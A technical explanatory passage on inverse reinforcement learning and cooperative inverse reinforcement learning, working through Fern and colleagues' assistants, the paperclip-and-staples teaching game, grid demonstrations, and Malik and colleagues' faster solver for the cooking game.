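In the door game, opening doors at random would have saved 25 percent, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78 percent. No students played without help, so the baseline is the calculated result for a perfect player. This probably understates the benefit, because real players take detours.

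Looking several steps ahead helped only slightly. With simulated players in the door game, the deepest search raised the saving from 54 to 62 percent but took 2.6 seconds per action instead of 0.03. These players followed the same policy that the search used to predict them, so this result may overstate the benefit. In the cooking game, searching ahead made no significant difference.

The third test used records of 810 requests to open or save a file on a computer with 226 folders. The assistant suggested three folders and revised its suggestions if the user went to a different one. A simulated user needed 1.23 clicks on average, compared with 1.37 using an existing program written for this task and 2.6 using the Windows default. Fern and colleagues acknowledge that simpler, specialised programs could handle all three tasks, but they wanted a general method that would save developers from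 designing each assistant by hand.

A later project, *NOPA* (2023), describes a household helper in much the same way. Both parties can see the world, but the helper must infer the goal.

### Why behaviour leaves the reward ambiguous

All these assistants start with a list of possible goals, but inverse reinforcement learning often has to consider every possible reward function. In that case, even after observing perfect behaviour, many reward functions could still explain it.

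Suppose someone in the three-room corridor always walks to the kitchen, from any room. A reward of 10 or 20 in the kitchen would explain this. If the kitchen's reward is 10, the office's reward could be anything up to about 7.71, the point at which a person in room 1 would turn back. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because every policy then has a value of zero and walking to the kitchen is as good as anything else.

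In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal, and treated the size of that set as the main difficulty of the field. They preferred rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. This excludes the all-zero reward, under which every policy does equally well. Later methods use similar margins. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) picks the reward that best separates the expert from a poor policy, such as one that acts at random. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) applies a similar idea to several imperfect demonstrators, and can also penalise rewards that make actions nobody took look optimal.

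These are reasonable ways to choose, but they aren't evidence about what the person wants. An indifferent person may behave in any way, including walking to the kitchen every time. A method that always recognised indifference would therefore have to misread some people who do have preferences, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out.

Watching the same person in another environment can provide evidence about her reward. If the corridor had five rooms and she still walked from the office end to the kitchen, the office would have to be worth less than about 5.94. More generally, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that for people who choose somewhat randomly, demonstrations under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant.

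The remaining ambiguity may not matter. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that all the plausible rewards may lead to the same outcome in a given application. For a robot that helps only in the three-room corridor, it makes no difference whether the office is worth 3 or 7. The value matters in the five-room corridor, where a robot that starts next to the office should go in if it is worth 7 and pass it if it is worth 3.

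### Bayesian and maximum-entropy IRL

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep all the candidates and give each a probability. They start from a prior over reward functions and use the Boltzmann rule to update it on each observed action. The all-zero reward then quickly becomes less probable, since it predicts random behaviour. Five steps in a row toward the kitchen have a probability of 0.59 under the corridor's 0.9 rule and 0.03 if both directions are equally likely. The scale of the rewards remains uncertain, because doubling every reward has the same effect on behaviour as doubling λ, the reliability parameter.

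The prior can include what the designer knows about the task, for example that most states have a reward near zero. With one such prior and a complete optimal policy as evidence, Ng and Russell's method gives the most probable reward. Ramachandran and Amir usually prefer the average over the distribution, because several very different rewards may each be fairly probable. They tested this on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect demonstrator. Their estimates were closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's, and the resulting policies lost less value.

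Computing the average requires many sampled reward functions and the optimal policy for each. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces the computation by sampling Q-values and calculating the rewards from them.

Ramachandran and Amir also proved that if a robot with a belief over rewards will learn nothing more, its best policy is to plan for the average reward as if it were the true one. In the corridor at even odds, the average reward is 5 at each end, and the best plan from room 2 is worth 4.28, the same as picking an end at once. Waiting for the person's first step is worth 6.94, but the averaged problem can't represent this because it leaves out what the robot will learn.

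Maximum-entropy IRL assigns probabilities to whole routes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for a distribution over routes that matches the demonstrator on average, for instance in miles of motorway and number of left turns. Many distributions do, so they choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the most evenly spread and so assumes nothing beyond those averages. When actions have certain outcomes, this gives

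P(route) ∝ exp(total reward of the route)

Two routes with the same total reward are equally likely, and a route whose total is lower by 2 is about one-seventh as likely. Fitting the demonstrator's averages then selects a reward. An all-zero reward would make every route equally likely, so it fits only a demonstrator whose averages look like those of randomly chosen routes.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, applied related ideas to more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers. Their model predicted the next turn and the route to a known destination. It also predicted the destination of an unfinished trip, which is the same problem the corridor robot faces.

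### A person with no reason to teach

Fern and colleagues assume the person is oblivious to the assistant's presence and beliefs. She may walk through a door the assistant has opened, because the door is part of the world state, but she never changes her actions in response to the assistant's misunderstanding of her.

Suppose the person in the corridor could always take a correct first step. Waiting for that step and following it would then be worth 0.9 × 8.57 = 7.71 instead of 6.94. If she shares the reward, she would benefit from this improvement as much as the robot. But the model fixes her accuracy at 0.9 before planning begins, so the planner can't consider it.

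If she changed her behaviour, the robot would have to interpret it differently. A step toward the kitchen would raise its belief that she was going there to 1 if it knew she was taking care, but only to 0.9 otherwise. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes this dependence on the human's whole policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games. The human's and robot's policies then have to be worked out together. In the game of paperclips and staples, the human does better by departing from what an expert would do alone.

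## Paperclips and staples: the smallest full CIRL game

The person beside the corridor walked just as she would have alone. In an example by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human knows that a robot will draw conclusions from what she does, and she can choose her action with that in mind.

A human and a robot make office supplies. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees what she made, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

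A paperclip and a staple together are always worth 1, so 50 of each is worth 50 whatever θ is. The robot's other two options are worth 90θ and 90(1 − θ), so each could be worth anything from 0 to 90. The human's two items are the robot's only evidence about which of these risky options, if either, is worth more than the safe 50.

This game has every part of the CIRL definition. The state records how many paperclips and staples there are and which round it is. The transition function adds new items to the stock based only on the human's action in the first round and only on the robot's in the second. With γ = 1, items made in either round count equally.

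### Apprenticeship in two phases

In apprenticeship learning, a person demonstrates a task and a robot then does a similar task without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this as a CIRL game with a learning phase, in which the two take turns, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone. The paperclip game has one action in each phase.

The robot only watches while the human works, as in ordinary IRL. The game therefore tests only IRL's other assumption, that the human acts as an expert in isolation (*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2018).

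### Acting on the average

The deployment phase is easier to solve, so we start there. The robot has seen the human's two items and will learn nothing more, but many values of θ may still be possible. The robot should act as if the average θ in its belief were the true value (Theorem 2 of the 2016 paper).

Suppose the robot thinks θ is either 0.2 or 0.6, with equal probability. Then 90 staples are worth either 72 or 36, which averages to 54. They would also be worth 54 if θ were 0.4, the average of the two values. The average worth of each of the other two options also equals its worth at θ = 0.4, because the worth of every option is linear in θ. At θ = 0.4, 50 of each is worth 50 and 90 paperclips are worth 36, so the robot makes staples. Staples are the worst choice if θ is 0.6, but they have the highest average worth.

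The theorem extends Ramachandran and Amir's result from the corridor case. The proof of that result covers tasks with many steps. A policy's value is the reward in each state multiplied by the expected discounted number of visits to that state, added up over all states. The visits depend on the policy and the transition function but not on the reward, so the average value of a policy over the belief equals its value under the average reward.

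Using the average θ in place of the average reward function works only if the reward is linear in θ. If a paperclip were worth θ², a robot with a uniform belief should value it at 1/3, the average of θ². Squaring the average θ would give 1/4.

In the paperclip game, the robot makes 90 staples if its average θ is below 4/9, 90 paperclips if it is above 5/9, and 50 of each if it is in between. If the robot has learned nothing, its average is 0.5 and it makes 50 of each.

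### The human's best response

An expert demonstrator, in the IRL sense, picks whatever earns the most on her own turn. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly 0.5, all three choices are worth 1, and the expert in the paper makes one of each.

A robot that expects this behaviour and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. The average of θ over that range is 0.25, so the robot makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips if it sees two paperclips. If it saw one of each, it would conclude that θ is 0.5 and make 50 of each. This is IRL followed by planning, and it is the robot's best response to an expert.

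Now suppose the human knows that the robot will react like this. Her choice of two items also decides what the robot makes:

| Human makes | Robot makes | Total worth | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

Two paperclips are better than one of each when 92θ > 51, that is, when θ > 51/92 ≈ 0.554. Two staples are better than one of each when 92(1 − θ) > 51, that is, when θ < 41/92 ≈ 0.446. Between these values, she should make one of each.

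At θ = 0.49, an expert would make two staples, worth 1.02. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the value of the robot's output rises by 4.1, from 45.9 to 50. The trade becomes less attractive as θ moves away from 0.5. At θ = 51/92, she gives up about 0.11 and the robot gains about 0.11, so she is indifferent. Russell (2019) uses the θ = 0.49 case in the lecture *Provably Beneficial AI*, with the rewards in dollars.

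The robot's best response to her new policy is the same as before. If she makes two staples, θ is now below 41/92, with an average of about 0.22, so the robot still makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each, θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, where the average is still 0.5, so the robot still makes 50 of each. Neither player can do better by changing policy alone, so the two policies form an equilibrium. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, calls it a pedagogic equilibrium and gives the proof.

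A robot that still believed it was watching an expert would wrongly take one paperclip and one staple as proof that θ is exactly 0.5, but it would still make the right items. In games with more options, the two readings of the human's choice can lead the robot to different actions. The block-building case covers which reading fits real people.

### How much teaching is worth

The expected total reward, averaged over all values of θ, follows from the rewards by simple arithmetic:

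| Arrangement | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Robot learns nothing and makes 50 of each | 51.50 |
| Human demonstrates as an expert | 69.00 |
| Human teaches, as in the equilibrium | 69.27 |
| Robot knows θ | 69.28 |

The better of the two items is worth 0.75 on average. If the robot learns nothing, the human's two items add an average of 1.5 to the robot's 50, for a total of 51.5. With an expert, the players make 92 of the better item between them, worth an average of 92 × 0.75 = 69.

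Teaching changes the outcome only when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, which happens in about 11 percent of games. In those games the total is 51 instead of an average of 48.5, a gain of 2.5. Averaged over all games, the gain is 0.27.

This gain is only about 0.4 percent. The robot can already infer almost everything it needs from ordinary expert behaviour, so teaching can help only when the choice is close. Teaching still achieves nearly all of the remaining possible gain, since even a robot that knew θ would add just 0.28 to the expert's total.

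The gain depends on the numbers in the example. If the robot could make 60 of each instead of 50, an expert's total would still be 69, because the robot would still respond to two staples with 90 staples. But the human would do better to make one of each for any θ between about 0.34 and 0.66, and teaching would add 2.4 instead of 0.27.

### An assumption that undermines itself

The example was designed to prove Theorem 3, which says that in some apprenticeship games an expert demonstration is not the human's best response to a robot that expects one. If πᴱ is the expert's policy and br(π) is the best response to π, this can be written as

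br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ

The inner br gives the robot's policy, which uses IRL, and the outer br gives the human's best response to that policy. The theorem holds if the two human policies differ at all, however little reward the difference adds.

IRL often allows for human mistakes, which a Boltzmann-rational model covers. The human in the paperclip game deliberately departs from expert behaviour because she understands the robot and wants the highest total reward. The better she understands it, the more reliably she does so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly instead of ones that earn the most reward. They also warn that wrong assumptions about users are a well-known way to expose bugs in software.

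A peer reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether the result arises only because the two players have different actions. In this game it does. If the robot, like the human, could make only two items, one of each would never beat two of the better kind, so the robot would need to know only which kind was better, and an expert's choice would show it that. If the human had the robot's options, an expert would make 50 of each for exactly the values of θ at which the robot should do so, and the robot could copy her. In longer tasks, two players with the same actions can still need to behave differently because they start in different places, as in the navigation experiment below.

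Another reviewer found it strange that both players know the probabilities of different values of θ, since the human simply has a preference, and suggested treating those probabilities as the robot's prior. That reading suits this game, where the human needs to know the robot's prior to predict its reaction. Suppose the robot were sure from the start that θ was between 0.4 and 0.6. If an expert made two staples, the robot's average estimate of θ would fall only to 0.45. At that value, 90 staples are worth 49.5, slightly less than 50 of each, so the robot would make 50 of each whatever an expert showed it.

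### Teaching for the reward

If the human wanted only to tell the robot as much as possible about θ, she would divide the range of θ into equal thirds. She would make two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each item if it is in the middle third, and two paperclips if it is above 2/3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this policy to illustrate Theorem 2. After seeing two staples, the robot acts as if θ were 1/6.

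The expected total is then 68.11, which is worse than the 69.00 from an expert who isn't trying to teach. At θ = 0.35, for instance, this human makes one of each and the total is 51, whereas making two staples would have led to 59.8. The robot learns more about θ on average, but some of that information leads it to a worse choice.

Research on optimal teaching looks for the examples that best help a learner learn. In CIRL, the human teaches only as much as the shared reward justifies. In the paperclip game, the human therefore chooses one paperclip and one staple only in the middle tenth or so of the range.

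### Agreeing on what the signals mean

The three possible demonstrations work as a code. Two staples mean "make staples", two paperclips mean "make paperclips", and one of each means "make some of both". The two players could also use the reverse code, in which two paperclips mean "make staples" and two staples mean "make paperclips". This is also an equilibrium, because each player does best to follow the reverse code when the other does. The reverse code's expected total is 68.28, slightly lower than the first code's, because the human usually makes the less valuable item herself.

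If the human uses the ordinary code and the robot expects the reverse one, the expected total falls to about 24.8, less than half of what they would get if the robot ignored her.

People are unlikely to choose the reverse code for paperclips, since the ordinary code matches what an expert would do anyway. The right reading may be less obvious in other tasks. Hadfield-Menell studied a game in which the human herself has to learn which option is best, and uses her actions only to signal to the robot. The pair can then learn as fast as possible, but can also do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes her signals differently from how she encoded them.

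An optimal policy pair presupposes such an agreement, and the 2016 paper's conclusion calls it "clearly infeasible" to program a human with her half of the pair. The two players could instead learn a code by playing repeatedly. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the human sees new private information in every round and the assistant sees only her actions. Each player follows its own learning algorithm, and the paper measures their success by how far their total reward falls short of a set fraction of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned.

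### Teaching a robot about a grid

The paperclip game is small enough to solve exhaustively. To test teaching in a larger task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a robot on a two-dimensional grid. In the learning phase, the human steers the robot along one route from the middle of the map while the robot's software observes. In the deployment phase, the robot starts from a random square and steers itself for the same number of steps.

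The reward varies smoothly across the map. It depends on several features, each strongest at a centre that both players know and weaker further away. The reward in a square is a weighted sum of the features' values there. The weights make up θ and range from −1 to 1, so some features raise the reward near their centres and others lower it.

An expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there. The robot learns where that spot is but little about the rest of the map, which is a problem when it later starts near another attractive or harmful spot.

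To find a better demonstration, the human has to predict what the robot will infer from each route. The robot uses maximum-entropy IRL, so it looks for weights that would produce the observed route's feature totals on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the simulated human choose the route τ with the highest

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the list of feature totals along the route, and φ_θ is the list the robot would expect, on average, from a human with the true θ. The first term is the reward she earns along the way. The second is a penalty, weighted by η, for the mismatch between the two lists.

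In an example with invented numbers, spot A is worth 1 per step and spot B is worth 0.8. One route spends nine steps at A. Another spends five at A and three at B, and uses one step for the extra walk. The robot expects a human with these preferences to spend five steps at A and four at B on average. The first route earns 9 and has a mismatch of 4² + 4² = 32, while the second earns 7.4 and has a mismatch of 1. If η is above about 0.05, the rule selects the second route.

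This rule only approximates the best response. The mismatch that matters is the reward the robot will lose by planning with the wrong weights, but calculating that loss for every possible route would take a lot of computation.

### Results with a simulated human

The experiment compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn sets of weights, with either 3 or 10 features. The main measure was the robot's regret, the reward it lost in deployment compared with a robot that knew θ. The second measure, KL divergence, compares the routes that a noisy human would take under the true reward and under the inferred one. The third is the distance between the true and inferred rewards. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives the averages, and lower is better throughout:

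| Measure | 3 features, expert | 3 features, teaching | 10 features, expert | 10 features, teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| KL divergence between routes | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Teaching did better on every measure, with F values above 962 and p below 0.0001. With 3 features, it almost eliminated the robot's regret. With 10 features, it cut regret by nearly three-quarters, even though the inferred rewards were only slightly closer to the true ones. The robot apparently learned the parts of the reward that mattered for its route but remained wrong about many of the others.

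These effects are far larger than in the paperclip game, but the two sets of numbers measure different things. The regret here counts only the robot's losses in deployment, not what the human gave up by taking a less rewarding route. The paperclip totals include the human's losses too.

The human was also simulated, using an exact model of how the robot would learn from a route. The robot used the same learning rule in every condition. The experiment therefore shows that a well-informed teacher can get much better results from an ordinary IRL robot, but it doesn't show that people would choose such routes. The p-value mostly reflects the number of paired samples (500), which the experimenters could have increased.

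One reviewer wondered whether expert demonstrations did badly only because the robot saw a single route. Several expert routes from different starting squares would probably reveal more of the map. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention earlier work by Cakmak and Lopes in which the teacher chooses the starting points and an expert acts from there. A human who can't choose where to start, or has time for only one demonstration, has more reason to depart from the expert's route.

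Students at the École Polytechnique in France later rebuilt Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiment on a 10-by-10 grid for a course project. Teaching generally brought the robot's estimate closer to the true θ, but the results varied so much, especially for regret, that the students called them less conclusive than the originals. Their project is weak evidence against the published figures, but it suggests that the size of the benefit depends on details of the set-up. The students also objected that the experiment is more about optimal teaching than collaboration, because the human finishes before the robot starts.

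### What the robot expects of its teacher

A follow-up test varied λ, the robot's estimate of how reliably the human picks good actions. The simulated human adjusted its demonstrations to each value, and the robot's regret was lowest at intermediate values of λ.

As in the workshop, the robot learns nothing at λ = 0. At the other extreme, it expects the human to take the single best route for each θ. Many values of θ share the same best route, so the human can't tell the robot which of them is correct. The paperclip game has the same problem, since an expert makes two staples whether θ is 0.1 or 0.4.

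A robot that expects some noise can tell more of these cases apart. It expects a human who strongly prefers one spot to stay near that spot, and a human who likes two spots almost equally to spend time at both. The robot can therefore learn about the human's preferences from the share of time spent at each spot, and a teacher can choose a route that divides the time to convey them correctly.

How much the robot can add also depends on how reliable the human actually is. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell studies a game in which the human tells the robot which action she prefers in each new situation, and compares a robot that learns her preferences with one that simply obeys. If she is nearly always right, obeying her works well and learning adds little. If she makes many mistakes, the learning robot learns more slowly, but in the long run it improves on her orders by much more. She could help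 it learn sooner by being more careful, but that would take more attention and effort.

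## Cooking together: how a CIRL game is solved

In the cooking task, the human and the robot work at the same time, whereas in the paperclip game the human finishes before the robot starts. The robot therefore has to help before it knows what the human wants, and she can correct its impression as they work. The task comes from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), which presents a much faster way to solve CIRL games.

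The human wants either a sandwich, made from one unit of meat and two of bread, or soup, made from one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. In each round, the human and the robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient or wait. Both earn 1 if the quantities match the recipe for the meal she wants, and 0 otherwise. The robot doesn't know at first which meal that is, and she can't tell it. This restriction represents the difficulty people have in stating their goals fully.

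Suppose there are two rounds, just enough for the soup's four units. The robot could start with meat, which both meals need, while the human makes tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. In the second round, the robot makes tomatoes if she made tomatoes and bread if she waited, and she adds whatever is still missing. This plan produces whichever meal she wants. It is easy to check but harder to find, because each player's best choice depends on what the other will do.

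### Two players with different information

The general model for such problems is the decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, in which several players share one reward and each chooses actions using only its own observations. A CIRL game is a Dec-POMDP in which the human observes the state and θ, while the robot observes only the state.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) proved that planning a limited number of steps in a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, even with two players. NEXP, short for nondeterministic exponential time, is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer could settle in exponential time if it always guessed correctly. For a Dec-POMDP, the computer would guess a policy for each player and then check whether the policies collect enough reward. "Complete" means the problem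 is among the hardest in the class.

No polynomial-time algorithm can solve a NEXP-complete problem. Researchers suspect the same is true of POMDPs, which are PSPACE-complete, but have not proved it. Exact methods take exponential time for POMDPs in the worst case, and most likely doubly exponential time for Dec-POMDPs. For n = 5, the exponential 2ⁿ is 32, while the doubly exponential 2 to the power 2ⁿ is about 4.3 billion.

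The proof uses a tiling puzzle, in which neighbouring tiles on a square grid have to fit together. Coin flips pick two positions on the grid, and each player sees one of them. Each player then names a tile for its own position, and both lose a point if the two tiles couldn't belong to the same valid tiling. They can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they have agreed on a valid tiling of the whole grid. A short game with 40 coin flips can therefore require them to agree on more than a million tiles, one for each square.

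In the 2002 journal version, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues showed that two-player problems remain NEXP-complete even if the players' combined observations always reveal the full state. CIRL games meet this condition, since the human sees everything, but they avoid the worst case because the robot has no private information.

### An imagined coordinator

*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) turns decentralised problems into problems for a single planner, an imagined coordinator who sees only the information that all the players share. The coordinator gives each player a rule for turning its private information into an action.

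In their small example, two players each see one shared bit and one private bit, then answer with a bit. Each player has 16 possible policies, so a direct search must compare 256 pairs. Once the coordinator has seen the shared bit, each player needs only a rule for the private bit. There are four such rules, which makes 16 pairs for each value of the shared bit, or 32 in total.

In a CIRL game, θ is the only private information, so the coordinator gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each θ and gives the robot a single action. In the kitchen, the first instruction might be "human: tomatoes for soup, wait for a sandwich; robot: meat". The coordinator doesn't know the recipe when it gives this instruction, but learns it from the human's action. Its belief about θ is always the same as the robot's.

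The coordinator acts alone and part of the state is hidden from it, so its problem is a POMDP. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that every CIRL game has a corresponding POMDP with |S|·|Θ| states, in which the coordinator can match the expected reward of any pair of policies. In two rounds, the cooks can produce 35 different combinations of ingredients, so with two recipes there are 70 states, not counting the round number.

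In a general Dec-POMDP, the coordinator would also have to track everything each player might have seen privately. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) notes that this happens even when each action's outcome is certain. The paper's method looks for an equilibrium, which may fall short of the best pair of policies, as the reverse code does in the paperclip game.

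The theorem implies that there is always an optimal pair of policies that depend only on the current state and the robot's belief, plus θ for the human (Corollary 1).

### Too many instructions

The coordinator's POMDP has few states but a great many actions. If the human has |Aᴴ| actions, there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| possible rules for her, and the coordinator can combine each with any of the robot's actions. The total is

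|Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ|

With three ingredients and the option to wait, each cook has four actions, so two recipes give 4² × 4 = 64 instructions. With two ingredients, each cook has three actions, which gives 27 instructions for two recipes and 2,187 for six.

The number of plans grows even faster. Value iteration for a POMDP compares conditional plans, which specify an action for now and a further plan for each possible observation. The coordinator observes the human's action, so with three human actions, every plan needs three follow-up plans. From 27 instructions, a solver can build 27 × 27³ = 531,441 plans for two rounds. The number rises to about 43 million with three recipes and 3.5 billion with four. The solver can discard plans that are never the best, but a simple solver has to generate them first.

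### Working out the human's reply

Malik and colleagues found that the solver doesn't need to search through rules for the human. Value iteration works backwards from the last round, so by the time it considers a robot action in an earlier round, it has already fixed how the robot would respond to anything the human does. Because the human knows θ, the solver can calculate the value to her of each action she could take.

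Let σ be a robot plan that starts with action aᴿ and continues with the plan v(aᴴ) if the human takes action aᴴ. Let α be the value of a plan from a given state, where the state now includes θ. Leaving out the discount factor for the moment, the human's action is worth

Q(s, aᴴ, σ) = Σ T(s′ ∣ s, aᴴ, aᴿ) × α of v(aᴴ) at s′, summed over the next states s′

The coordinator wants the rule δ with the highest average value over the possible θ. The action that a rule assigns to soup makes no difference to its value when the human wants a sandwich. The best rule therefore consists of the best action for each recipe, chosen separately:

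max over δ of Σ b(θ) Q(θ, δ(θ)) = Σ b(θ) max over aᴴ of Q(θ, aᴴ)

This gives the modified Bellman update:

α of σ at s = R(s) + γ × max over aᴴ of Q(s, aᴴ, σ)

Suppose the robot's plan is to make meat, then make tomatoes if the human made tomatoes and bread if she did anything else. Without discounting, her first action has these values:

| Human's first action | She wants soup | She wants a sandwich |
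|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 1 | 0 |
| Bread | 0 | 1 |
| Meat | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 1 |

If she wants soup and makes bread, for example, the robot adds more bread and spoils the soup. The update takes the highest number in each column, so this plan is worth 1 for either meal. The solver has calculated eight numbers instead of comparing 16 rules. If the robot instead planned to add tomatoes after the meat whatever she did, the highest numbers would be 1 for soup and 0 for a sandwich, an average of 0.5.

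Only the robot's actions are left to search. With three actions per player and six recipes, there are three options instead of 2,187. Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is still optimal, and that the time and memory for each step fall by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|, which is 729 here. For teams whose information forms a hierarchy, *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (2024) also avoids choosing all the actions jointly, by having a central planner decide for one player at a time.

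### A cook who makes mistakes

The coordinator's solution is optimal only if the human follows her rule perfectly. The modified update can drop this assumption, because it needs only the probability of each of her actions. The solver replaces the maximum with an average:

α of σ at s = R(s) + γ × Σ π(aᴴ ∣ Q) × Q(s, aᴴ, σ), summed over her actions

The human's policy π can be any function of the Q-values, including the Boltzmann rule from the workshop. In the corridor case, Fern and colleagues' assistant also modeled its user as Boltzmann-rational, but that user ignored the assistant. In the CIRL game, the Q-values include the robot's response, so the human still tends to pick actions that help the robot understand her.

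In the soup example, only one action is correct for her in each round. With a reliability of λ = 5, she makes tomatoes first with a probability of 98 percent, and if the robot follows the plan above, the soup comes out right 96 percent of the time. With λ = 1, these figures fall to 35 and 17 percent.

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) had already solved a small cooking game with a Boltzmann-rational human. In their version, she sees the robot's action before choosing her own. The robot has a belief about her goal, she has a belief about the robot's belief, and so on without end. To avoid this regress, they assumed that she can work out what the robot believes, and treated any errors she makes in doing so as part of the noise in her actions. Their method divides the range of possible beliefs into a grid, so unlike the later method, it doesn't guarantee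 an optimal policy.

### Time and memory

Malik and colleagues timed both versions of exact value iteration on games with two ingredients:

| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.071 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.111 seconds |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.158 seconds |
| 5 | Out of memory | 0.219 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.307 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster than the standard one. With four or more, the standard update used up the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory.

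The plan counts above explain most of this pattern. Going from two recipes to three multiplies the number of two-round plans by 81, and the standard solver's time rose by a factor of 89. With the modified update there are only 3 × 3³ = 81 two-round plans, however many recipes there are. Each extra recipe adds only one more set of values to calculate for each plan.

Adding ingredients increases the computation for both methods, because both cooks have more actions and every plan must include a follow-up for each human action. With three ingredients, the standard version hadn't finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

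For larger games, Malik and colleagues added their update to two approximate solvers. The first, POMCP, is a tree search that simulates many ways the game could continue and concentrates on the promising ones. With four ingredients and four recipes, the adapted version reached an average value of 0.63 in 30,000 simulations, compared with 0.43 for ordinary POMCP and 0.51 for FV-POMCP, a variant designed for teams. These averages varied widely, by 0.12 to 0.22 either way. The difference was clearer with two recipes and six or seven ingredients, where only the adapted version solved the game. One of the games Malik and colleagues solved had about 10 billion states.

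The second solver, point-based value iteration, calculates values for a sample of beliefs instead of all of them. With five ingredients and an hour of computing, the standard version found a plan worth 0, while the adapted one reached the maximum of 0.9025, or 0.95², which would be the value of certain success after two rounds with γ = 0.95. In a comparison with four recipes, the standard version scored 0.45, about half the maximum, and the adapted one scored 0.68, about three-quarters. The standard solver's plan therefore probably worked for two of the recipes and the adapted solver's for three.

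The adapted search also had an advantage in a second game, where a human and a Mars rover take turns driving over a 5-by-5 grid to collect rocks, and only the human knows which kinds are valuable. When the rover could take more than one step per turn, both existing tree searches ran out of memory almost immediately, but the adapted search solved the two-step version within two hours.

The modified update still doesn't make CIRL games easy to solve in general. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, planning over beliefs is still too slow for a robot to do while it is helping someone. Laidlaw and colleagues report that all the games researchers had solved before 2025 had about ten possible goals or fewer. Their Minecraft assistant handles far more by combining tree search with neural networks.

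### Waiting for a sandwich

The faster solver let Malik and colleagues compare CIRL with IRL in games with three ingredients and different numbers of recipes. In the IRL version, the human cooks as if she were alone, and the robot knows this and responds as well as it can. The CIRL pair always made the right meal, while the IRL pair failed up to half the time.

The sandwich and soup game shows why. In both versions, the robot starts with meat. An IRL human who wants soup is equally likely to start with any of the three ingredients, and one who wants a sandwich starts with meat or bread. If the robot sees bread, its estimate of the probability that the human wants a sandwich rises only from 50 to 60 percent, and it has to commit before it learns more.

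In the CIRL game, the human makes tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. A person cooking alone would have no reason to wait, but here the robot can infer from it that she doesn't want soup. They can still finish the sandwich in two rounds, because it needs only three units and the cooks can make four.

Fisac and colleagues' game has a similar moment. The human wants soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad. On her second turn she waits, although someone who wanted salad would have added spinach. A pragmatic robot, which expects her to teach, concludes that she wants soup and helps her finish it. A literal robot sees the same actions but interprets them as if she thought it already knew the recipe, so it never works out what she wants.

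They also compared the two approaches with four recipes and different levels of human reliability:

| Human | Correct meals with IRL | Correct meals with CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| λ = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| λ = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Never errs | 71% | 100% |

The CIRL pair did about as well with a fairly unreliable human (λ = 2.5) as the IRL pair did with a perfect one. At λ = 1, neither pair did well, because a human this erratic often makes the wrong ingredient herself.

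### When the robot has the wrong model

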